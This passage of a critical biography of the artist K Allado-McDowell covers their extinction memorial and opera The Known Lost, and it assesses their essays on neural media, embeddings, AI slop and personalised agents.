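Allado-McDowell's next opera came out of an artistic block. They told Cornelius that they had struggled to think about anything except extinction and the loss of biodiversity, which they called "really debilitating" in the 2025 talk. They still saw animals as a form of intelligence, as in the elephant seal chapter of *Pharmako-AI*, and it seemed frivolous to them to play with AI while animals were disappearing. Extinction had also frightened them, so they decided to look at the data.

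Allado-McDowell and a research assistant searched paleobiology databases for every known extinct species. They found 180,285 scientific names, which Allado-McDowell and some journalists round up to 200,000. Cornelius cites estimates that between 5 and 50 billion species have existed and that about 99% of them are gone. On those figures, the list covers between one in 27,000 and one in 275,000 extinct species. The list also overrepresents species with shells or bones, which fossilise far more readily than soft bodies. Allado-McDowell found the size of the gap "extremely liberating" because it showed them how little anyone knows.

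The list became the libretto for Act I, and the exhibition served as a rehearsal for that act. *The Known Lost*, Allado-McDowell's first solo show, ran at Swiss Institute, a contemporary art space in Manhattan, from 7 May to 7 September 2025. In the basement gallery, seven cloth backdrops surrounded a lectern with a microphone and a set of thick books containing the names. Visitors could read or sing from the books over a recorded score with sounds of running water and cracking ice, as a singer demonstrated at the opening. Reading the whole list without a break, at one name every three seconds, would take just over six days.

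Accounts of the show differ on the number of books and who wrote the music. Cornelius, writing before it opened, expected six books, one for each mass extinction including the present one. The critic Droitcour (2025), reviewing the finished installation in *Cognitive Technologies*, counted seven volumes in black leather. He also credited the music to Allado-McDowell, whereas Swiss Institute's *The Known Lost* (2025) credits Skye. The gallery's credit is more likely to be right because it was presenting his score.

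### Who made what

The documented use of AI in *The Known Lost* was for the pictures, which Allado-McDowell made with Midjourney, a program that generates images from written descriptions. They show a memorial in the mountains beside a lake, in sky blue and yellow ochre, with names cut into sheer rock and tiny hooded figures on the paths. The pictures reminded Droitcour of M. K. Čiurlionis, a Lithuanian artist of the early twentieth century who painted dreamlike castles on cliffs. The backdrops are digital images printed on thin fabric, though they look painted.

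Allado-McDowell conceived the work and compiled the list of species with their assistant. Skye wrote the score, and visitors supplied the voices. The words came from the scientists who had named the species. GPT-3 is not credited, which is a change from *Pharmako-AI*. The change was sensible because the model sometimes generated false information, and an invented species would have spoiled a memorial.

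### Mourning and the human centre

Allado-McDowell told Cornelius that they had "taken great pains" to stop the work from feeling mournful. They had come to see extinction as a natural process that had repeatedly cleared the way for new forms of life. They also wanted the work to loosen the belief that humans are the centre of everything. In *'Decenter the human'*, an article in Dazed magazine (Waite, 2025), they compared the shock of giving up that belief to the shock of learning that the Earth goes round the sun.

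Droitcour admired the show but experienced it differently on both counts. He wrote that "Melancholy permeates The Known Lost" and that Allado-McDowell "keeps the human at the center". He contrasted it with an exhibition by the French artist Pierre Huyghe, reviewed alongside it, whose machines made him feel small and out of place. The form of Allado-McDowell's work supports his reading. A visitor stands at a microphone in the middle of the room and pronounces Latin names that humans invented for other creatures. The gallery compared the monument to a gravestone. Still, reading a few dozen names from thousands of pages could also make a visitor feel small, so the show may do part of what Allado-McDowell intended.

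Another difficulty is that the list mixes extinctions people caused with those they did not. Because the names come from fossil databases, the great majority must belong to species that, like the trilobites, died out long before humans existed, and the losses people have caused are hard to notice among them. Swiss Institute adds that extinction "necessarily leads to adaptation", but this offers little comfort, since the species that adapt are the ones that survive, and recovery after the worst extinctions took millions of years. The list permits either of two responses that Allado-McDowell described. They acknowledged that such long spans of time could make a person passive, but said that the same spans could also show someone that they belong to "a cumulative process" in which everything they do matters.

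### The energy objection

AI uses a lot of electricity and water, which makes it an awkward tool for ecological mourning. Waite raised this problem by citing an earlier work, *Nature Manifesto* (2024), in which the musician Björk and the artist Aleph Molinari used AI to recreate the voices of extinct animals. Commenters on Instagram told Björk to stop using AI and to look up how much water it uses. Waite also raised the issue with Allado-McDowell, though he quoted no such complaints about *The Known Lost*.

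Allado-McDowell answered that they were "as much a critic as anybody" and were trying to work out what could turn a toxin into something healing. The reply returns to the idea of the *pharmakon*, but it is weak. A poison can become a medicine at the right dose, but someone has to specify the dose, and Allado-McDowell didn't say how much energy their images had used.

They had made a better argument in the talk that February. They said that companies were giving up their climate goals to compete in AI, and that because the technology uses so many resources, society has to decide which uses deserve them. They favoured work such as decoding whale calls and mapping the Earth from satellites. It is hard to say whether the backdrops meet that standard, because a scene painter could have made them without AI. Generating the seven pictures probably used little electricity, even with many discarded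 attempts. The more serious worry is that a respected artist's use of a commercial image generator makes the whole industry look more benign.

### The monument and Act II

The exhibition was also a proposal by Allado-McDowell, who wants to carve all the names into the walls of an abandoned quarry, an idea taken from Italy's old marble workings, and have the opera performed there. The type designer Jeremy Mickel is to provide the lettering, which draws on alphabets no longer in use and the shapes of animals. The form of the letters would show a species' family and when it appears in the fossil record.

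Swiss Institute's text compares the result to a Rosetta Stone that could last for thousands of years. Scholars could use the original Rosetta Stone to decipher hieroglyphs because it carried the same decree in Greek, which they could still read. A wall of names in a coded alphabet would need a similar key beside it.

In Act II, whenever a species dies out, performers would add its name to the wall in a ceremony, which Allado-McDowell suggested broadcasting. Living people may share responsibility for these extinctions, unlike most of those on the fossil list. But the ceremonies could honour only species that scientists had already named, and many disappear before anyone describes them.

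In May 2025 the monument had no site and Act II was still in development. Alison Coplan, who curated the exhibition, argued that visitors were already starting to make the monument by performing the text, "because now it's in all of our minds". *Song of the Ambassadors* was also unfinished that spring, two and a half years after its preview. It is unclear whether either opera or the monument has advanced since 2025.

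## Essays and talks on how AI shapes identity, 2023 to 2026

After publishing *Air Age Blueprint* in 2023, Allado-McDowell increasingly wrote essays and gave lectures about how AI affects the people who use it. Their main contribution is a theory of neural media, their term for media built on neural structures, including AI and brain-computer interfaces. They argue that people come to see themselves through the categories that the media of their time use to measure them. In their view, AI is now replacing crude categories, such as age and sex, with positions in a statistical model.

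### A healing AI, and a residency in Berlin

In *Play with AI* (2023), an essay for the magazine of the Museum of Modern Art (MoMA) in New York, Allado-McDowell asked readers to imagine an AI that heals. They explained on The Good Robot that November that medicine was their model for good technology because "it's hard to say that healing somebody is a bad thing". They included social and creative healing as well as physical healing, and wanted engineers to work on what people already know is making them ill.

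The comparison with medicine is risky. Doctors agree on what a broken leg is, and drugs are tested before they are prescribed, but nobody has a comparable diagnosis for a sick society, and a company could call almost any product healing. Allado-McDowell recognized some of these problems. They said healers need a Hippocratic oath, and complained that people in Silicon Valley turn psychedelic insights into pitches for investors.

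Allado-McDowell gave a TED talk in April 2023 titled "Our Creative Relationship With AI Is Just Beginning". They expected a flood of AI pictures and, according to Axios, said "It's mostly going to be garbage", though a new medium could still produce genius. Axios also noted that the session's speakers said little about how AI would affect artists' incomes.

Later that year the Gropius Bau, an exhibition hall in Berlin, made Allado-McDowell its first writer in residence. Gropius Bau's *A Programme on Artificial Intelligence* credits them with inspiring Ether's Bloom, a season of exhibitions, talks and podcasts that began in June 2023. The residency was to produce three essays, but a 2025 Long Now Foundation reading list includes only two, "Designing Neural Media" and "Neural Interpellation", so the third may never have appeared. Interpellation is the philosopher Louis Althusser's word for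 how a society makes people into particular kinds of subject by the way it addresses them. In Gropius Bau's *AI All Around Us*, a podcast from the residency, the journal's editor Robert Maharajh said he believed Allado-McDowell had written their pieces entirely without AI.

Allado-McDowell has also taught at the architecture and design schools SCI-Arc in Los Angeles, Strelka in Moscow and IAAC in Barcelona. SCI-Arc lists Allado-McDowell under history and theory. Their biographies don't give courses or dates for the teaching. The biographies describe the consulting only as work for think tanks and institutions that want to "align their work with deeper traditions of human understanding", and don't name any clients.

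### Models that look like selves

*Designing Neural Media* begins with the idea of dimensions. A person can walk around a house in three dimensions, draw it as a blueprint in two, or reduce it to one, its price. A neural network needs many more. Even a two-by-two-pixel picture takes four numbers to describe, and each further layer adds more. Allado-McDowell expects this structure to enter everyday thought, much as people began to imagine the brain as electrical after the discovery of electricity.

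Allado-McDowell describes two reactions that they consider mistakes. The first is to treat a model as a self, as the Google engineer Blake Lemoine did in 2022 when he became convinced that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. (The essay mistakenly calls the chatbot Meena, which was LaMDA's predecessor.) The second is to treat the self as a model, and conclude that human consciousness is only pattern recognition and the sense of somebody inside is an illusion. Allado-McDowell worries that this second view could make people nihilistic, and suggests that Buddhist traditions, which have long experience with the idea of an empty self, might help.

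They propose that meaning arises between people, machines and the language they share, so neither side has to contain all of it. This is a reasonable account of reading, but it leaves Lemoine's question open, because two beings can make meaning together whether or not both feel anything. The argument from dimensions is weaker, because a survey with fifty questions also places people in a fifty-dimensional space, and a person chatting with an AI sees one line of text after another. If high dimensionality changes how people think, it must do so through particular products and decisions.

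### Four kinds of media

The term "neural media" came out of *Song of the Ambassadors*, the opera in which a brain-wave cap influenced the projections. Allado-McDowell wanted a term that covered both the AI and the sensor. They told The Good Robot that in the opera's unpublished study, listeners' brain waves differed significantly between the sung passages and the long gong passages.

In the Long Now talk of 25 February 2025, Allado-McDowell set out the theory as a history of four media types. Each takes thirty years to mature and become dominant, and each has its own kind of space, content and identity.

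| Medium | Period | Space | Content | Identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast | 1920–1950 | Centralised | Programs | Demographic |
| Immersive | 1950–1980 | Distributed | Experiences | Self-constructed |
| Network | 1980–2010 | Circulatory | Memes | Fractal |
| Neural | 2010–2040 | High-dimensional | Hallucinations | Embedded |

Broadcasting sends one signal to many people. In the early decades, they gathered around a set to receive it. The ratings company Nielsen attached a device called the Audimeter to radios and televisions to record when they were on and which station they were tuned to. Broadcasters sorted the audience by age and sex and made shows for each group, and viewers learned from the shows what people like them were supposed to be. The whole theory is based on this feedback loop, in which a medium measures its audience and then shapes it.

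The account of immersive media comes from the historian Fred Turner's book *The Democratic Surround*. During the Second World War the Committee for National Morale, whose members included the anthropologists Margaret Mead and Gregory Bateson, worried that sending a single message to a mass audience encouraged fascism. The committee preferred surroundings full of images, where visitors would choose their own paths and so practise being free individuals. At MoMA in 1943 the designer Herbert Bayer let visitors step inside a globe whose inner surface showed the world's air routes. Allado-McDowell points out that this globe presented the promise of world peace from a military pilot's viewpoint. They follow the dome through American pavilions abroad, hippie communes and virtual-reality headsets to the Sphere, a giant entertainment venue in Las Vegas.

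On a network, people pass the content along themselves. Identity becomes "fractal" because users drift through echo chambers, and some are radicals one year and on the opposite side the next. In neural media, the content is hallucinated. Allado-McDowell applies that word, which most people use for an AI's false statements, to everything a generative model produces, because the same process of prediction produces both true and false sentences. When Kuo and Lee gave artists a questionnaire about AI for the journal *October*, Allado-McDowell began their reply by distinguishing organic from synthetic hallucinations.

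Turner supplied most of the history up to the internet. The idea that each medium absorbs the one before it comes from the media theorist Marshall McLuhan, who wrote that "The content of any medium is always another medium." Allado-McDowell added the fourth type, the timetable, and the comparison by space, content and identity.

The timetable does not match the history well. In 1950, Allado-McDowell's date for the dominance of television, fewer than one American household in ten owned a set. Immersive media should have been dominant by 1980 under this scheme, but far more people were watching television than visiting installations or light shows. Allado-McDowell introduces network media with Douglas Engelbart's demonstration of networked computers, which he gave in 1968, in the middle of the immersive period. Allado-McDowell allows for overlap by saying that the types grow out of one another,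 which makes the scheme more realistic but also makes it hard to say what evidence would count against it.

In the talk, Allado-McDowell was frank about this, calling it "my little scheme" and "a kind of artificial framework". The follow-up essay, *Neural Media* (Allado-McDowell, 2025), states more firmly that the world is halfway through a thirty-year cycle, so AI can still be shaped. Allado-McDowell chose the dates, so they can't be used to work out how much time is left. The practical advice still holds, because it is generally easier to change a technology before people and institutions depend on it.

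### What it means to be an embedding

An embedding is a list of numbers that places a person or thing in a model's space, where similar things lie close together. Allado-McDowell's example is a lender that uses AI to score borrowers. Suppose the model describes each borrower with two numbers between 0 and 1, one for debt and one for late payments. Ana is at (0.2, 0.1), Ben at (0.3, 0.1) and Carl at (0.9, 0.8). Ana is 0.1 from Ben and √(0.7² + 0.7²), or about 0.99, from Carl. If most people near Ana and Ben repaid their loans, Ana gets a good score based on the records of people she has never met.

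Real embeddings can have hundreds of numbers, and a model learns them from data, so many don't correspond to anything a person could name. The score then reduces the position to one figure, as the price did with the house. Allado-McDowell says this figure can determine whether they can rent or buy a home, so it affects their sense of self even when they disagree with it. They make the same argument about car insurance based on driving data and about social media feeds. They also hear people describe themselves statistically, as in the top 20% for height or one of the 2% with a certain personality type.

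The consequences are real, but most of the examples don't require AI. Lenders have used statistical scores since the middle of the twentieth century, and personality types are about as old. The theory also doesn't account for a difference from broadcasting. A television viewer knew she was a woman of thirty and could recognise herself in a show aimed at women of thirty, whereas a borrower sees only that the bank refused her. To show that embeddings form identities as demographics did, somebody would have to find people whose idea of themselves shifted towards the model's representation of them. Fitness trackers may be the best place to look, because they show users how they rate and what to do about it.

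The theory is also mainly about the people AI measures, while Elisa Giardina Papa's video *Cleaning Emotional Data* (2020) is about the workers who prepare the data for those measurements. The Gropius Bau exhibited the video during Ether's Bloom. Giardina Papa worked remotely for several companies, labelling facial expressions so that engineers could train emotion-recognition systems.

### Does slop come from the middle?

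AI slop is bland or garbled machine-made content, produced cheaply and in bulk. Allado-McDowell compares it to a fast-casual food bowl, "made to please the largest possible audience, yet satisfies no one", and connects it with "mid", slang for mediocre. Their technical explanation is the most testable claim in the essay, but it is mostly wrong. They argue that slop comes from the centre of the bell curve used to train variational autoencoders, an early kind of image generator.

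The first half of a variational autoencoder compresses a picture into a short list of numbers, and the second half rebuilds the picture from the list. Training penalises both errors in the rebuilt picture and lists that stray too far from a bell curve centred on zero. To make a new picture, the program draws a random list from that curve and runs it through the second half.

When the list has many numbers, these draws almost never land near the centre, so almost no pictures come from there. With 100 numbers, z₁ to z₁₀₀, the distance from the centre is √(z₁² + … + z₁₀₀²), which averages about 10 and is between 8 and 12 for more than 99% of draws. This happens because of the same high dimensionality that Allado-McDowell considers central to neural media.

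Autoencoders do produce bland pictures, but this is because they blur details missing from the list. If the list doesn't show whether a mouth is open or shut, the second half gets the smallest average squared error by producing a picture halfway between the two, which is blurred. This is quite close to what Allado-McDowell means by "mid".

Allado-McDowell also says that the bell curve gave early art made with generative adversarial networks (GANs) its look. A GAN is a different design, in which one network makes pictures and a second tries to tell them from real ones. The second network can easily detect blurred averages, so the training discourages them. However, GAN users often restricted the random input to the region near the centre of the curve, which gives cleaner pictures that look more alike. This supports Allado-McDowell's intuition, but users could change this setting.

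Garbled slop fits the explanation even less. A hand with six fingers is a mistake, since the typical hand in photographs has five. The talk's Facebook pictures of soldiers and enormous piles of babies are hardly average either. Allado-McDowell placed them at the middle of American ideology but admitted, "I don't understand who it's for." The people who run such accounts may just post many pictures and make more of whatever gets clicks.

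The claim is closer to the truth for language models, where a low temperature does make writing predictable. To choose a word, a program raises each of the model's probabilities to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales them to add up to 1. If three words have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, a temperature of 1 leaves these unchanged. At 0.5 they become about 66%, 24% and 11%, and at 0.2 the first word gets 92%.

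But it favours the most common choice, which is different from the average. Words have no order from low to high, so they have no middle. The difference is clear in Allado-McDowell's own footnote, where they report that leading language models all choose roughly the same blue when asked for a favourite colour. Blue is the most popular answer, whereas an average of everyone's favourite colours would be closer to a muddy grey.

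At a temperature of 1, an untuned model writes with roughly the variety of the text it learned from, so the essay is also wrong to describe such models as "built to be mid". Much of the sameness arises later, when companies train the model to give answers that people rate highly. Allado-McDowell had noticed this effect in the 2023 podcast. They found ChatGPT "much more constrained" than the earlier tools and recommended writing in short turns, so that the person keeps changing the direction. Their observation is better evidence than the bell curve, though it comes from one writer's experience. To measure the sameness, researchers would have to give many models the same open-ended prompts, repeat them at several temperatures, and compare the answers with those of a similar number of people.

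### An agent for everyone

Alignment means making AI systems act as people intend. In the first Berlin essay, Allado-McDowell suggested aligning AI by observing what it does to people, and asked whether companies pursuing a market should design it. By 2025 Allado-McDowell thought designers had settled on a different approach, fitting each user with an agent, an AI that carries out tasks on someone's behalf. This approach avoids the need for a single oracle with one right answer for everybody, because each agent only has to suit its owner.

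They cited announcements from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Apple about voice control, software that monitors the screen, and memory stored on the device. They added that such product ideas had circulated for a decade or more, since before alignment was a common concern. This weakens their case, because companies that wanted personal assistants before they worried about alignment probably wanted them for commercial reasons.

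Allado-McDowell criticises personalisation more convincingly than they explain why companies chose it. An agent that knows its user's history can reduce slop by replacing bland default answers with relevant ones, but it can also use that history to find where the user is easiest to influence. Allado-McDowell imagines "sloptimized" media aimed at groups, individuals, or even separate sides of one personality. They cite the chatbot company Character.AI, whose products already offer lonely people an imitation of intimacy, "sometimes with disastrous results".

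Another problem is that the agent acts on an embedding of the user that it builds from past behaviour, and people often do things they would rather not do. An agent for somebody who gambles late at night could help them keep gambling. Fitting agents to their owners also gives no guidance when an owner wants to hurt someone else, or when two owners want the same thing.

Allado-McDowell advises people to notice how a system perceives them and to be clear about their own motives before using it. They compare the media to a forest, where some animals survive by looking like something else. The advice is sensible but leaves most of the work to the user, who knows far less about the system than its makers do. Allado-McDowell addressed responsibility more forcefully in the Good Robot interview, recalling that *pharmakon* can also mean a scapegoat. People can blame a machine for decisions that a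 person made. This risk was one reason they put only their own name on the cover of *Pharmako-AI*. The other was that both names would not fit elegantly.

### Whales, fungi and the whole Earth

Allado-McDowell's most hopeful proposal is to train AI on data about other species and the Earth. They said in the talk that today's embeddings are "very human-centric" and "very product-centric", so people who look for themselves in them see themselves as consumers. They pointed to Project CETI, which records whales and uses machine learning to study their calls, to the Society for the Protection of Underground Networks, which maps fungi, and to NASA's models of the Earth from satellite images. A model that combined such data would represent humans as one species among many.

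*Air Age Blueprint* applies the idea to politics. After describing a government that represented other species, Allado-McDowell typed "we might call this…" and GPT-3 supplied the word "symbiontocracy".

A model could learn to predict a whale's next click the way a language model predicts the next word, but that alone would not reveal what the clicks mean. People can check a chatbot's sentences because they already know the language. Nobody can check whale clicks this way, so researchers would have to match the sounds to what the animals were doing and test their guesses.

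Allado-McDowell concedes the main danger, that a complete model of the Earth could lead to "total capture of terrestrial space". They call it the last and largest dome. They list human populations among the things such models would track, along with weather, fires and migrating animals. Even the wildlife data could do harm, because poachers could use the same maps as conservationists to find rare animals. Allado-McDowell proposes no rule about who should hold the data.

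A more basic difficulty is that they describe climate change and species loss as problems of coordination, not information. If so, it is not obvious why more sensing would help. They answer that people who saw themselves as one species among many might begin to act differently. Perhaps, but many people have known for decades that they depend on other species, and species loss has continued.

### Activity in 2026

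Allado-McDowell's latest documented activity is from September 2026, when the Southbank Centre in London held Creative Intelligence, a three-day festival of art and technology. PACT (Planetary Art Culture Technology), a collective that includes Allado-McDowell, curated the festival. Keri Elmsly, a former executive at the company behind the Las Vegas Sphere, founded PACT in 2025. The digital art magazine Right Click Save (2026) announced that Allado-McDowell would join the artists Sougwen Chung and Andrew Thomas Huang on 11 September for a discussion called "The Image After AI", hosted by the magazine's founding editor, Alex Estorick.

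Estorick (2026) interviewed four PACT members before the festival for *In Search of Creative Intelligence*. Allado-McDowell said they were still developing *The Known Lost*, their opera and monument to extinct species. They said the libretto had 187,000 names, up from 180,285 in 2025. They now credited conservationists as well as paleobiologists, which may explain the increase.

Estorick also asked how artists could reach the public without helping institutions launder their reputations. Allado-McDowell replied that spectacle and "artwashing" had become "ambient operating conditions", and asked what institutions would look like without those incentives. In 2017, while running Google's art program, they had looked for people inside the company who would listen to artists. Now they thought art affects the wider world only when it is "fully free to be itself". They were less hopeful about AI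 than in the Long Now talk, but still saw a use in feeling alienated by systems larger than ourselves, because it allows us to see how those systems shape us "and to accept or resist what we see".
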